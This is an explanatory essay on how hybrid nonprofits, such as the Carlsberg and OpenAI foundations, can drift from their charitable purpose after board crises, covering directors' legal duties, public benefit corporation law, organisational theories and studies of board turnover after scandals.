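# Mission drift in hybrid nonprofits after governance crises and leadership turnover

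## What a hybrid nonprofit is and how its mission can drift

A hybrid nonprofit is a charity that owns or controls a business, or that earns much of its income by selling things. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation, which funds scientific research, controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg, and the OpenAI Foundation controls the company that makes ChatGPT. A hybrid nonprofit's founding documents state its purpose, and a small board of directors is responsible for pursuing it. Sometimes a scandal, a dismissal or a mass resignation removes most of the board at once. If the business also needs money at that time, the new directors are under pressure to find it, and the charity may drift from its purpose as it rebuilds.

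The arrangement is more common than it sounds. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, lists Carlsberg, Rolex, IKEA and the chocolate maker Hershey as examples, and reports that Denmark has roughly 1,400 business-owning foundations, which account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity. In the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Julie Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay use "hybrid" more broadly, for any organisation that pursues social and commercial goals together, including companies not owned by a charity. The narrower sense is more useful for studying drift, because one can check a charity's conduct against its legal purpose.

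### How a charity can own a business

A nonprofit may make a profit but may not pay it out to the people who control the organisation, a rule lawyers call the non-distribution constraint. Peppiatt explains in *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* that the surplus has to go back into the organisation's work. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known economic account of why the rule is useful, arguing in 1980 that some buyers cannot judge what they are buying. A patient in an emergency cannot shop around for a hospital, and has some reason to trust one whose owners cannot keep the money saved by giving worse care.

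The constraint has two gaps that matter for hybrids. It limits where the money may go but not how the charity uses it, so a charity could double its revenue and spend all of it on further growth without breaking the rule. It also applies only to the charity itself. If a charity holds shares in a company, any other shareholders may profit as they would from any company.

Hospital joint ventures are the most developed example of shared ownership. In *Fiduciaries, Constituencies, and the Duty of Loyalty in Modern Nonprofits*, Aprill and Horwitz (2025) describe ventures in which a nonprofit contributes its hospital and all its other operating assets, and investors contribute cash. The Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, once barred tax-exempt hospitals from such ventures. Since a 1998 ruling, it has allowed them provided the charity keeps majority control and the charitable purpose overrides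 any conflicting duty to maximise profit.

### Public benefit corporations and the power to appoint

A charity can also hold its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, created its version in 2013. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

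The statute gives outsiders little means of holding directors to that balance. Directors owe no duty to the people who stand to gain from the public benefit. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, may sue over the balancing. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

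*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the first court ruling on these duties, issued on 29 July 2026. A private PBC needed capital, and a committee of independent directors negotiated a deal with two existing investors, who received debt convertible into shares. Conversion would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Current and former stockholders sued, mainly arguing that the committee had not tested the market properly. Directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value for stockholders, but the court held that directors of a PBC must balance all three interests instead. It dismissed the claims under a rule that protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve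 it. The ruling can help protect a mission, because directors may put the public benefit ahead of the highest price, but it can also put the mission at risk, because they have much the same freedom to hand over control when the company needs money.

PBC status alone therefore gives little protection, and a charity's control over its company depends more on who chooses the directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company when a restructuring closed in October 2025. Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. If it had only ordinary voting shares, the foundation could lose any vote. But it also holds exclusive rights to appoint every director and to replace directors at any time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, traces these rights to a separate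 class of shares, Class N, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that the rights will continue after a public sale of shares.

This kind of control does not depend on wealth, so it appeals to a charity whose business must keep selling shares to grow. It also concentrates the risk in the few people on the charity's board, who decide who runs the company. A change in the board's membership can therefore matter more than a change in the ownership of billions of dollars' worth of shares.

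### What directors owe, and to whom

American law gives the directors of a charity two undisputed duties. The duty of care requires them to supervise the organisation with reasonable attention. Courts apply it leniently. Under the business judgment rule, they leave a decision alone if the board reached it through a sensible process, unless the board was grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith and in what they reasonably believe to be the charity's best interests "in light of its purposes". The quoted words come from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes restatements of US law. In a 2021 passage reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*, the institute reasons that a private trust has identifiable beneficiaries who can enforce it, but a charity generally has none, so its directors owe their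 duties to the purposes themselves.

It is disputed whether there is a third duty, of obedience to the charity's purpose. In *Manhattan Eye, Ear & Throat Hospital v. Spitzer* (1999), a New York court called it axiomatic that a board must see that the charity carries out its mission, and used the term "duty of obedience". *Nonprofit Governance*, a legal outline, notes that an American Law Institute draft avoided the term. In *Unruly Boards*, Faul and Kumaran (2026) would drop obedience as a separate duty because they consider it impractical and largely redundant, but would keep it as a principle underlying the other two. Sugin objected to modelling nonprofit law on business law in *Resisting the Corporatization of Nonprofit Governance*, and has continued to defend obedience as a separate duty.

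The disagreement matters in practice only if the duty of loyalty is defined narrowly, as a ban on self-dealing. A board could then steer a charity away from its purpose carefully, honestly and without personal gain, and breach only the duty of obedience. If loyalty already extends to the charity's purposes, as Aprill and Horwitz hold, a separate duty of obedience adds little.

Few people can challenge a hybrid nonprofit when its mission drifts. Shareholders of an ordinary company can vote directors out or sue them, but a charity has no shareholders. Donors come closest to filling that role, though courts seldom let them sue. Courts also turn away beneficiaries, such as students who try to force a university to sell certain investments. Customers can take their money elsewhere, but someone who buys a beer or a chatbot subscription is judging the product and may not know that a charity is behind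 it. In most cases, only the state attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer who supervises charities on the public's behalf, may sue.

Peppiatt's study of one anonymous New York legal-aid charity suggests how little a board may oversee when nobody is checking. The directors were nearly all lawyers, and the charity followed almost every recommended governance practice. Yet 45% of the directors who answered a survey did not know what the executive director earned, and only 27% of those who said they knew came within $10,000 of the right figure. The charity still appeared to be fulfilling its mission well. Although this is only one case, it suggests that a passive board is not proof of drift.

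Hybrids add a difficulty of their own when a director sits on the boards of both the charity and the business. Such a director owes loyalty to whichever organisation's board is meeting, regardless of how they came to hold the seat. When the two organisations deal with each other, California law lets the transaction stand if the shared directors disclose their position and do not vote, or if the terms are just and reasonable. Aprill and Horwitz observe that abstaining may be impossible when most of a board's members are shared. The charity's board, its best-placed enforcer, would then have to challenge decisions that the same people made on the board of the business.

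### Where drift becomes visible

Mission drift is a lasting move away from the charitable purpose, and it can show in the stated purpose, the spending, the people served, and control. The leading academic definition is different. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, defines drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they take it to be. That definition suits the study of reputation, but under it a charity with skilful publicists could abandon its purpose without drifting. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that theorists need to say what a "mission" is before they can say what "drift" is. The objection is strong for any charity with several purposes, since a move away from one may be a move towards another.

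The YMCA, which began as a Bible study group started by George Williams in London in 1844, is a familiar example of a shift in stated purpose. According to Inquirer Business' *Beware when your organization goes adrift from its core purpose*, the organisation promoted its fitness programmes more and its biblical training less in the 1970s and 1980s, when its revenue was falling. A charity can change its emphasis in this way without amending its founding documents, so the public description of its work deserves as close a reading as its charter.

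Spending is easier to count but harder to interpret as a sign of drift. The OpenAI Foundation held interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about 2.5 cents in grants for every $100 held. This ratio is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of drift, because the foundation had received its new shareholding only in late October and shares are not cash. If the holdings stay this large and the grants stay this small for years, spending will have become a sign of drift.

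Microfinance institutions, which lend to the poor, are the standard example of a change in the people served. Grimes and colleagues cite research by Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz on how these lenders can drift by making larger loans. Those loans go to wealthier clients, and the lender stops serving the poor borrowers it set out to help, even while its total lending grows.

A charity can lose control of its affairs even if it keeps its own board. A subsidiary of Lifespan, a health system, was the sole voting member of New England Medical Center, a charitable hospital in Boston. The hospital kept its own board and had minority seats on the boards above it, but those seats were not enough to protect it. A federal court found in 2010 that Lifespan had power over the hospital's finances, strategy and contracts with insurers, and therefore owed duties to the hospital.

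A charity can depart from past practice and remain faithful to its purpose. It can even close without drifting. The American Law Institute gives the example of a charity that dissolves and passes its assets to another charity, which will use them for similar ends, because the purpose will be better served there. By the same standard, a charity may drift in order to stay open. Grimes and colleagues likewise argue that inconsistent action can be a useful adaptation to a changed environment. An article from the State Bar of Michigan adds that a charity that means to shift its purpose should formally amend it.

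### Three events that arrive together

A governance crisis is a public breakdown in who runs an organisation. Leadership turnover is any replacement of the chief executive or directors, including a planned retirement. A reconstituted board is one where a large part of the membership has changed within a short time after a crisis or a change of control. A need for capital is a financial condition, and it can arise without any conflict among a charity's leaders.

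Each of these can occur without the others. The YMCA's change of emphasis followed a fall in revenue, and the PBC in the Delaware case gave up control because it needed funds. Neither account involves a scandal. But one event also tends to bring on the next. In 2013 the head of the Metropolitan Council on Jewish Poverty, a New York charity, was arrested for stealing more than $5 million, which led the city to suspend millions in funding. A need for money can also cause a crisis, when directors fall out over how far to go to get it. OpenAI had all three at once after November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nearly all the directors then left. The company's need for capital has not eased since. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that Altman has called a public sale of shares the "most likely path" for that reason.

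If a charity replaces its board after a crisis and its charitable spending falls over the next two years, three explanations fit the figures. The new directors may care less about the charity's purpose. Money may have run short, so that the old directors would have made the same cuts. Or the commercial side may have outgrown the charitable side long before, in which case the crisis was a symptom of drift already under way. Battilana and her co-authors give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. An organisation needs financial stability to survive, so even a board that has had no crisis may come to give more time and resources to revenue than to the mission.

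One way to separate the effects of board turnover and money shortages on mission drift would be to compare charities that rebuilt their boards while well funded with charities that ran short of money but kept their directors. Such cases are hard to find, and the comparison could still mislead. A shortage might cause drift only when the board is inexperienced, so neither cause would be enough alone. The choice of new directors also depends on the finances, since a charity that needs capital has reason to recruit people who know how to raise it.

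Reconstituting a board by definition changes who holds power, so counting new directors alone as drift would assume the conclusion. Control has drifted if people outside the charity have gained the power to appoint directors, or if the remaining directors are no longer free to put its purpose first.

Dates can help show whether a new board caused a change, because a change that began before the crisis cannot be that board's work. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, four years before its board broke up in November 2023. Starting the history at the breakup would wrongly attribute to the new directors a commercial turn that their predecessors began.

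## Theories of why a new board would change the mission, or keep it

A charity whose board is replaced after a crisis can drift from its mission in three ways. In drift by preference, the new directors want different things than the old ones did. In drift by pressure, they want the same things but have worse options, usually because money is short. In drift by selection, people outside the charity choose its directors, because they hold its money or could cripple it by leaving. More committed directors would help against drift by preference, and a large unconditional gift would help against drift by pressure, but neither remedy would work for the other problem.

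Economists and organisation theorists have written about all three, though mostly with ordinary companies or stable charities in mind. Few considered what happens when most of a board leaves at once, so applying their work to a rebuilt board requires some inference.

### What the directors want

Hansmann's theory of contract failure holds that people trust nonprofits largely because those in charge have less reason to cut quality if they cannot keep the savings, a restriction known as the non-distribution constraint. The theory applies best to donors, since someone who pays for famine relief abroad never sees whether the food arrives. Hansmann thought contract failure was much weaker for the services that nonprofits typically sell, such as nursing homes and summer camps. The *Michigan Law Review*'s *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* would limit the theory to donors. A hybrid nonprofit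 gets most of its revenue from customers, so on either view the non-distribution constraint is a weaker safeguard for a hybrid than for a soup kitchen.

The evidence that nonprofits deserve more trust than for-profits is mixed. In *The Pitfalls of Profits* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, 2004), the economist Burton Weisbrod cites research on kidney dialysis centres. Nonprofit centres generally gave longer sessions than for-profit ones and had significantly lower death rates, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. He also cites a 1984 study of nursing homes whose patients were about equally ill on arrival. The for-profit homes gave more than four times as many sedatives as the church-run homes, and sedated patients are cheaper to look after. But this difference could come from the churches' religious values rather than the rule against paying out profits. *Rethinking the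 contract-failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy.

New directors are bound by the same non-distribution constraint as the old ones, so they cannot pocket the surplus either. But the constraint removes only one motive for changing the mission, so it does not ensure that the new board will behave like the old one. Directors may still want growth, prestige or the good opinion of investors, and they can pay executives in ways that bring back some of the profit motive. In studies of hundreds of hospitals, Weisbrod and a colleague found that nonprofits facing more competition tended to shift their chief executives' pay from fixed salaries towards bonuses. Such bonuses typically depend on financial results, which are easier to measure than charitable ones. Weisbrod left open whether the hospitals' social goals suffered.

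Directors can also disagree about the mission when none of them has anything to gain. Organisation theorists use the term "institutional logic" for the beliefs and practices that people in a field take for granted. At a microfinance institution, a former banker may see larger loans as prudent, while a former social worker may see them as abandoning the poor. *Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) describes a study of such lenders by Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado, which found that former bankers and social workers formed rival groups, and that lenders could avoid this conflict by hiring inexperienced people and training them. A charity rebuilding its board can hardly do the same, because it recruits directors for their experience.

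Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay recommend that a hybrid's board include people from both backgrounds, with a chair who keeps them from splitting into camps. At IDEES, a French social enterprise that provides temporary work, the chair, Pierre Choux, met directors individually between meetings, explained each side's views to the other and held regular dinners. If a crisis removes such a chair, the board may split into factions even if its mix of backgrounds stays the same, and the larger faction will get its way. Statistical studies of business executives on charity boards test more directly how much directors' backgrounds matter.

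### When the same directors face a worse choice

Weisbrod's main argument is that an organisation's sources of income partly determine its behaviour, even if nobody's motives change. In 2001 the YMCA had revenue of $4.1 billion, which made it the largest American nonprofit by earned income. It was expanding into wealthy neighbourhoods, and critics accused it of abandoning poor ones. The YMCA replied that it served people of all incomes and that its upscale branches often subsidised memberships for low-income families. Weisbrod thought it would probably not have expanded into wealthy neighbourhoods if donations and grants had paid for everything. Nobody can check that, but the mechanism is plausible, because managers who need fees will look for people who can pay them.

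Commercial partnerships can also divert money in ways that no director intended. In 1996 St. David's, a nonprofit health system in Austin, Texas, partnered with the for-profit chain Columbia/HCA, partly for the chain's buying power. The Internal Revenue Service later revoked St. David's tax exemption, saying that the system had not kept clear control. A jury eventually restored the exemption, but the legal fight used up money that St. David's had set aside for local charities, including clinics for the poor.

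Resource dependence is a more general theory from the 1970s. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) argued in *The External Control of Organizations* that organisations come under the influence of whoever supplies what they need to survive. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, trace the theory's idea of power to the sociologist Richard Emerson, who held that A has power over B to the extent that A controls something B values and cannot get elsewhere. A funder that a charity could easily replace therefore has little power over it, even if its grants are large.

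Two of Pfeffer and Salancik's own studies examined dependence on governments. In one, they asked Israeli managers how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area the government had created. The larger the government's share of a firm's sales, the more its managers said they would sacrifice. In the other, American defence contractors that depended more on government business replied more favourably to women seeking jobs, as affirmative action law encouraged them to do. These are only correlations, but in both cases greater dependence went with more support for a public goal. Resource dependence pulls an organisation towards whatever its resource providers want, which need not be profit. A charity that relies on donors who care about its mission may therefore hold to it more firmly.

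Pressure from funders can by itself cause drift, even when directors care only about the mission. In an invented example, funders want such a board to end a charity's free service. Keeping the service is worth 10 to the mission, in whatever units the directors use, but it carries a 0.4 probability that the funders will leave, which would set the mission back by 50. The expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, which is more than the gain of 10, so the directors end the service for the sake of the mission.

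A board like this stands firm only if the gain from doing so is greater than the expected loss, which is the probability of losing the funders multiplied by the loss if they leave. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 50, that probability must be below 0.2. At 0.1, the expected loss would be 5, and the same directors would stand firm. They would also stand firm at 0.4 if savings or other donors reduced the loss from the funders leaving to below 25.

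Suppose that a new board cares just as much about the mission but also values business growth, and that giving way would bring growth worth 8 to its members. At a probability of 0.4 both boards give way, so an observer can't tell their motives apart. At 0.1 the old board stands firm but the new one gives way, because it weighs a gain of 10 against 5 + 8 = 13. The best time to judge a rebuilt board is after financial pressure has eased. If it then restores what it cut, the pressure probably caused the cuts. If it doesn't, its members may want different things from the old board, although some concessions are hard to undo whatever the directors want, such as selling shares or closing a clinic.

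The example also assumes that the funders make only one demand. Suppose instead that they will make six, and each concession sets the mission back by 10. A board that considers each demand separately gives way every time and loses 60. If refusing the first demand would have prevented the rest, the expected loss from refusing would have been only 20. So a loyal board can still do serious damage through a series of compromises that each look sensible. It can also overestimate the risk that the funders will leave, especially if its only information about that risk comes from the funders.

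Grimes and colleagues argue that rich charities are also at risk of mission drift. They distinguish core changes, which affect what an organisation offers and to whom, from peripheral changes to supporting activities such as administration. They propose that core changes are most likely when leaders have either very little money to allocate freely or a great deal. Leaders who are short of money must please outsiders, while those with plenty can pursue pet projects. They give the example of America Online, whose soaring share price allowed its chief executive to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Leaders between these extremes tend to concentrate on doing their existing work frugally. This is a proposition rather than a finding, but if it is right, a very large gift could relieve outside pressure on a charity to change its mission while giving its leaders more freedom to change it to match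 their own preferences.

### When other people choose the directors

An organisation that depends on a supplier can find alternatives, join an association, form an alliance, offer the supplier a board seat or merge with it. Davis and Cobb rank these responses by how much freedom the organisation gives up, and describe the board seat as "trading sovereignty for support". The supplier's representative gains an interest in the organisation's survival and a vote on its board. A charity that has just lost most of its board has many seats to offer when it most needs support.

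Outsiders can influence who joins a board without asking for a seat themselves. *External Control of Organizations* (2003), a later edition of Pfeffer and Salancik's book, has a chapter on executive succession as "a mechanism for environmental effects". In this theory, an organisation in trouble appoints people who seem able to solve its most pressing problem, and they then run it according to what they know. *Organizational performance and adaptation* (1991), a study of 290 California hospitals over seven years, found that hospitals changed the composition of their boards as conditions around them changed, and that the rate of change depended on their performance. *Breaking with the Past* (Weemaes and Bruneel, 2019) reports that social enterprises have recruited more directors with business skills as governments cut funding and private competition grew. A new board's preferences may therefore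 result from the financial pressure that preceded it.

Selecting directors who share the funders' outlook can be harder to see than pressuring directors, because the funders don't have to threaten anyone and each director can vote sincerely. A lack of open conflict on the board is therefore weak evidence that a charity is independent.

Emerson's definition of power covers employees and members as well as funders. Staff whom an organisation cannot replace have power over it, as OpenAI's board found when employees revolted against its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The threat of losing people can push a charity towards business, but it can also protect the mission. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse Sunbeam's heating pads and humidifiers, hoping to earn millions of dollars. According to Weisbrod, more than 2,700 members quit, which cost the association over $1 million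 in dues, and the chief executive and several other senior officials lost their jobs.

There is less evidence than the theory's fame suggests that organisations give board seats to those they depend on. Davis and Cobb point out that the early studies compared whole industries, not individual companies. One result seemed to show companies sharing directors with their competitors, which American law has forbidden since 1914. This was probably because the industry categories were too broad, grouping DuPont's chemicals with Avon's cosmetics. By the 1990s, executives tended to think that giving a supplier a seat was a bad idea, because directors owe their loyalty to the company. Charities may behave differently, since many give board seats to large donors, but studies of companies cannot establish that.

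### Answering to two sets of people

Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, identify two difficulties for a hybrid's directors, who must account for both social and financial results and answer to several groups at once. These groups judge directors by different standards, and after a crisis they are unlikely to press equally hard. Lenders and investors can ask for quarterly figures and withhold money if they dislike them, whereas the people the charity serves usually have no figures to judge by and no money to withhold.

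How this leads to drift depends on how closely the charitable work and the business are connected. *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations* (Wolf and Mair, 2019) distinguishes "differentiated" hybrids, which pursue profit and their social mission through separate activities, from "integrated" hybrids, which pursue both through a single activity. The Carlsberg Foundation is close to the differentiated type, because selling beer and funding science are separate activities. If its directors came to favour the business, the accounts would probably show less money reaching scientists. A charity that employs disadvantaged people to do paid work is integrated. Its wage bill could stay the same while it gradually hired more skilled and less needy workers, so an observer would have to look at whom it hired.

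### How a mission can survive

A more commercial board may also be good for a charity. Suppose a charity earns $10 million a year and spends 80% of it on charitable work. A new board expands the business until it earns $50 million and spends 30% on charitable work. Charitable spending has risen from $8 million to $15 million, but someone who measured drift by the share alone would conclude that the new board had weakened the charity's mission.

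This depends on the business making money. *Should nonprofits seek profits?*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005, found that nonprofits were often too optimistic about their ventures and that their executives tended to confuse revenue with profit. There is some evidence that charities learn, however. Worth's *How Non Profits Can Use Business as a Force for Good* describes an analysis of 14 years of applications to Enterprising Non-Profits, a Canadian funder, which found that applicants tied their commercial plans more closely to their social goals over time. But under resource dependence theory, the applicants may only have learned to write what the funder wanted to read.

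The most detailed case for optimism is Smith and Besharov's study of the first ten years of Digital Divide Data, a nonprofit founded in 2001. The nonprofit employed disadvantaged people in Cambodia and later Laos, including orphans, disabled people and women rescued from sex trafficking, to enter data for paying clients. It also funded their education and helped them move to better jobs. The study drew on visits, board meetings, 34 interviews and more than 3,000 documents.

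In its early years the charity began hiring mainly on the basis of need, and some applicants typed about eight words a minute. In 2004 a new director with a business background read the accounts and told the board that the charity would run out of cash in less than three months. The leaders then focused on making the business viable without abandoning the social mission. In 2005 the charity asked the general manager of its Phnom Penh office to resign after he repeatedly put efficiency ahead of the workers' development. By 2009 the leaders were again focusing more on expanding the charity's social impact. Revenue grew from $2 million in 2010 to over $11 million in 2015, and the number of workers who had moved on to better jobs rose from more than 400 to 900.

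Smith and Besharov attribute this to stable commitments combined with flexible methods. The leaders saw the two missions as both conflicting and interdependent. They also had what Smith and Besharov call guardrails, which were experts, outside partners and formal roles tied to each mission. When the charity favored one mission too heavily, the people responsible for the other objected. The director who gave the warning in 2004 was protecting the business, which the charity needed in order to offer jobs.

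One success cannot show how often this works, and Smith and Besharov chose the case because it was unusual. One of them was also a friend of the founder, Jeremy Hockenstein. He stayed throughout, so the charity never operated under entirely new leaders. Because most of its guardrails were people and relationships, a mass resignation would remove the experts and strain the partnerships, leaving mainly the formal roles, which a new board could fill as it liked.

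The flexibility could also conceal drift. The founders had hoped to open offices in poor rural villages but never did, and the manager in Laos tried hiring college graduates. This was drift if the mission was to help the very poorest, but it may have been sensible if the mission was to help disadvantaged people into better jobs.

### What each theory predicts

The table applies each theory to a hybrid that has rebuilt its board and needs money. Most entries are inferences, because the theorists seldom addressed this situation directly.

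| Theory | Stated purpose | Spending | People served | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract failure (Hansmann) | No change | Surplus stays inside the charity but may go on growth | Donors keep most of their protection; paying customers have less to begin with | No change |
| Commercial income (Weisbrod) | Becomes vaguer | Moves towards activities that pay | Shifts towards people who can pay | Commercial partners gain influence |
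| Resource dependence (Pfeffer and Salancik) | Moves towards what the main funders value | Follows the funders' priorities | Shifts towards groups the funders favour | Funders, or staff who could leave, gain a say over board seats |
| Competing logics (Battilana and co-authors) | Same words, read differently | Follows the stronger faction | Follows the stronger faction | Moves between factions without any change in legal rights |
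| Dual accountability (Ebrahim and co-authors) | No clear prediction | Falls on the charitable side if the business is separate | Changes if business and charity are one activity | Directors answer most to whoever can press hardest |
| Kinds of drift (Grimes and co-authors) | Broadens to cover new activities | Core changes when money is very scarce or very plentiful | New main clients after a core change | Tighter management or a more varied board after criticism |
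| Guardrails (Smith and Besharov) | Commitment holds while its interpretation changes | Swings between business and mission within limits | Changes within limits | Each side keeps its defenders |

Stated purpose is the least useful sign for telling these theories apart, because a charity can keep its wording under almost all of them. A broader statement still matters because it may reflect what Grimes and colleagues call "abstracting", in which an organisation rewrites its purpose widely enough to cover both its old and new work. They also expect outsiders to object less when a change looks deliberate and well coordinated, so a competent new board could move a charity far from its purpose and attract less criticism than a muddled board that barely moved it.

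Evidence of selection has to come from the details of each appointment, namely who proposed the new director, who could have vetoed the choice, and what the charity needed from the director at the time.

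## Statistical studies of boards after a crisis and after business executives join

Large data sets show how many directors leave after a scandal, who tends to replace them, and how the organisation's finances change over the next few years. They rarely record who proposed a new director or what the organisation needed at the time. Most studies using such data cover companies, which have to publish corrections to their accounts. Research on charities has grown since 2008, when the Internal Revenue Service began requiring them to report significant thefts on Form 990, their annual public return.

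### Who leaves a company's board

Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001, meaning that they corrected earnings they had already published. He followed their outside directors, who have no other relationship with the company. At the 264 companies whose restatements lowered their reported profits, 48% of outside directors left within three years of the restatement, compared with 14% in the three years before.

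The restatements did not cause all of that increase. Companies that overstate their profits are often doing badly, and directors tend to leave such companies. Srinivasan therefore compared each company with one in the same industry that had performed about as well but had not restated its accounts. These similar companies lost 33% of their outside directors over three years, which leaves about 15 percentage points to attribute to the restatements, less than half of the 34-point rise. A shortage of money can lead many directors to leave even without a scandal. Srinivasan cites a 1990 study by Gilson, in which only 46% of directors remained after their companies reorganised in bankruptcy.

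The accounting failures still contributed to the departures. Directors were more likely to leave after severe restatements. Members of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, were also more likely to leave than other outside directors of the same company. Both groups faced the same poor results, so the results alone cannot explain this difference. When a restatement was purely technical, for example because an accounting rule had changed, only about 19% of outside directors left.

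*A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) also compared restating companies with similar ones. Chief executives and chief financial officers were more than twice as likely to leave after a restatement, and directors were about 70% more likely. The result for directors nearly agrees with Srinivasan's if directors leave at a steady rate. Srinivasan's 48% is only about 45% more than 33%, but Arthaud-Day and colleagues measured how quickly people left among those still in post. By that measure, Srinivasan's figures imply that directors left about 63% faster after a restatement.

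Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2006) report in *The reputational penalty for aggressive accounting* that 60% of companies that announced restatements in 1997 or 1998 lost at least one top manager within 24 months. They contrast this with two 1999 studies that found no increase in turnover after accounting violations or fraud.

Even by the larger estimates, turnover was milder than a mass resignation. The companies that had overstated their profits had about five outside directors each, so two or three per company left over three years. Those who stayed could pass on what they knew about the organisation and the reasons for its practices. A charity that loses nearly its whole board within weeks lacks this continuity, so these averages probably understate how much it could change.

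### Whether directors jump or get pushed

Marcel and Cowen (2014), in *Cleaning house or jumping ship?*, compared two explanations for directors' departures after 63 frauds. A board may remove directors to restore the company's standing and keep its backers' support, or directors may leave to protect their own reputations. Srinivasan's results fit either explanation, and he could not rule out voluntary departures.

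Only 78 of the 2,016 outside directors in Srinivasan's study were sued, and wherever he could find the terms of a settlement, the company and its insurer had paid it. But three years after their company admitted to overstating its profits, directors had lost about 25% of their seats on other boards. Pozner (2007), in *An Exploration of the Social Mechanisms Driving the Consequences of Earnings Restatements*, found that outside directors of large listed companies were more likely to leave if their board was more independent. She took this as a sign that they were leaving by choice.

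Why directors leave affects who remains to defend a charity's mission. If a board removes the people responsible for a failure, the directors who were doing their job stay. If directors leave to protect their reputations, those who stay may be the most committed, or they may be the ones no other board wants. Some directors may also leave before a fraud becomes public, a pattern studied by Desmond Tsang and co-authors in research that Jezer-Morton describes in *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle*. A history that begins with the scandal would miss those departures, and the board might already have lost its sceptics by then.

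### Who replaces them

Companies usually respond to a scandal by appointing more outside directors. Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, studied 87 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before the manipulation was detected, these companies had fewer outside directors than similar companies, and their audit committees met less often. Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues (2006), in *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud*, found that the share of outside directors rose at companies accused of fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001.

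Companies show the same pattern after restating their accounts. Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and Varma (2009), in *Voluntary vs. Forced Financial Restatements*, compared companies that corrected their accounts voluntarily with companies that were forced to. Companies with more independent boards were more likely to make the correction voluntarily. Both groups then added independent directors, and after three years their boards were about equally independent. An early conference version of Arthaud-Day and colleagues' study, *A Changing of the Guard* (2005), also found that restating companies were more likely to hire a chief executive from outside and to split the roles of chief executive and chair.

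Some of these changes would probably have happened without a scandal. American stock exchanges began requiring at least three outside directors on audit committees in 1999, and a 2002 law required every member of those committees to be independent. Srinivasan points out that in an earlier version of Farber's study, the number of outside directors rose about as much at companies with no fraud. Farber had also not matched the comparison companies on performance, and poor performance can itself change a board.

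Appointing independent directors, the corporate remedy, is also of limited use to a charity. An independent director can protect a company's shareholders without sharing a cause with them, because most shareholders want the same thing. If a charity for blind people filled its board with independent directors who knew nothing about blindness, they might keep excellent accounts while the charity's money gradually went to other purposes.

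### Charities that report a theft

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) examined the thefts that charities reported on Form 990 between 2008 and 2012. A charity must report any theft or unauthorised use of its assets that exceeds $250,000, 5% of its assets or 5% of its gross receipts. The study found 764 reports from 682 charities and paired each one with a charity of similar size and type that had reported no theft that year. Only 319 of the reports included an estimate of the loss, and these estimates averaged $1.5 million.

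The charities that reported thefts had weaker oversight. About 52% had an independent audit, compared with 67% of the others, and 66% had a conflict-of-interest policy, compared with 76%. But their boards were nearly as independent, with an average of 81% independent directors, compared with 84% at the other charities. More than half of the charities in each group had wholly independent boards. Once Harris and colleagues accounted for conflict-of-interest policies and for family or business ties among the charity's leaders, the share of independent directors made no clear difference to the risk of theft.

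Most charities therefore cannot respond to a scandal by bringing in outsiders, as companies do, because their directors are already outsiders. They have to look for a different kind of outsider, and donors seem to favour people with financial skills. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2019) reports an experiment by the researcher Lauck, who asked people to imagine they had given $250 to a charity whose chief financial officer was later caught stealing. In one version, the charity reorganised its board by requiring directors to have financial expertise, barring employees from the board and reviewing its finances regularly. This raised the amount people said they would give. Firing the chief executive, who had not known about the theft, made it lower than if the charity had done nothing.

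Real donors also respond to reforms. *Spreading the News*, a study of donations after charities disclosed thefts, found that giving fell, and fell further if the press covered the theft. Giving fell less when the charity recovered more of the money or reported improvements to its governance. A charity that needs to win back donors therefore has good reason to recruit directors who reassure them, which is a mild form of drift by selection.

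But donors can regain their trust in a charity that has changed its purpose. The reforms that reassured people in Lauck's experiment concerned money, and a charity could adopt all of them while serving different people than before. A recovery in donations is good evidence that a charity has persuaded donors their money is safe, but weak evidence that it still does the work it was set up to do.

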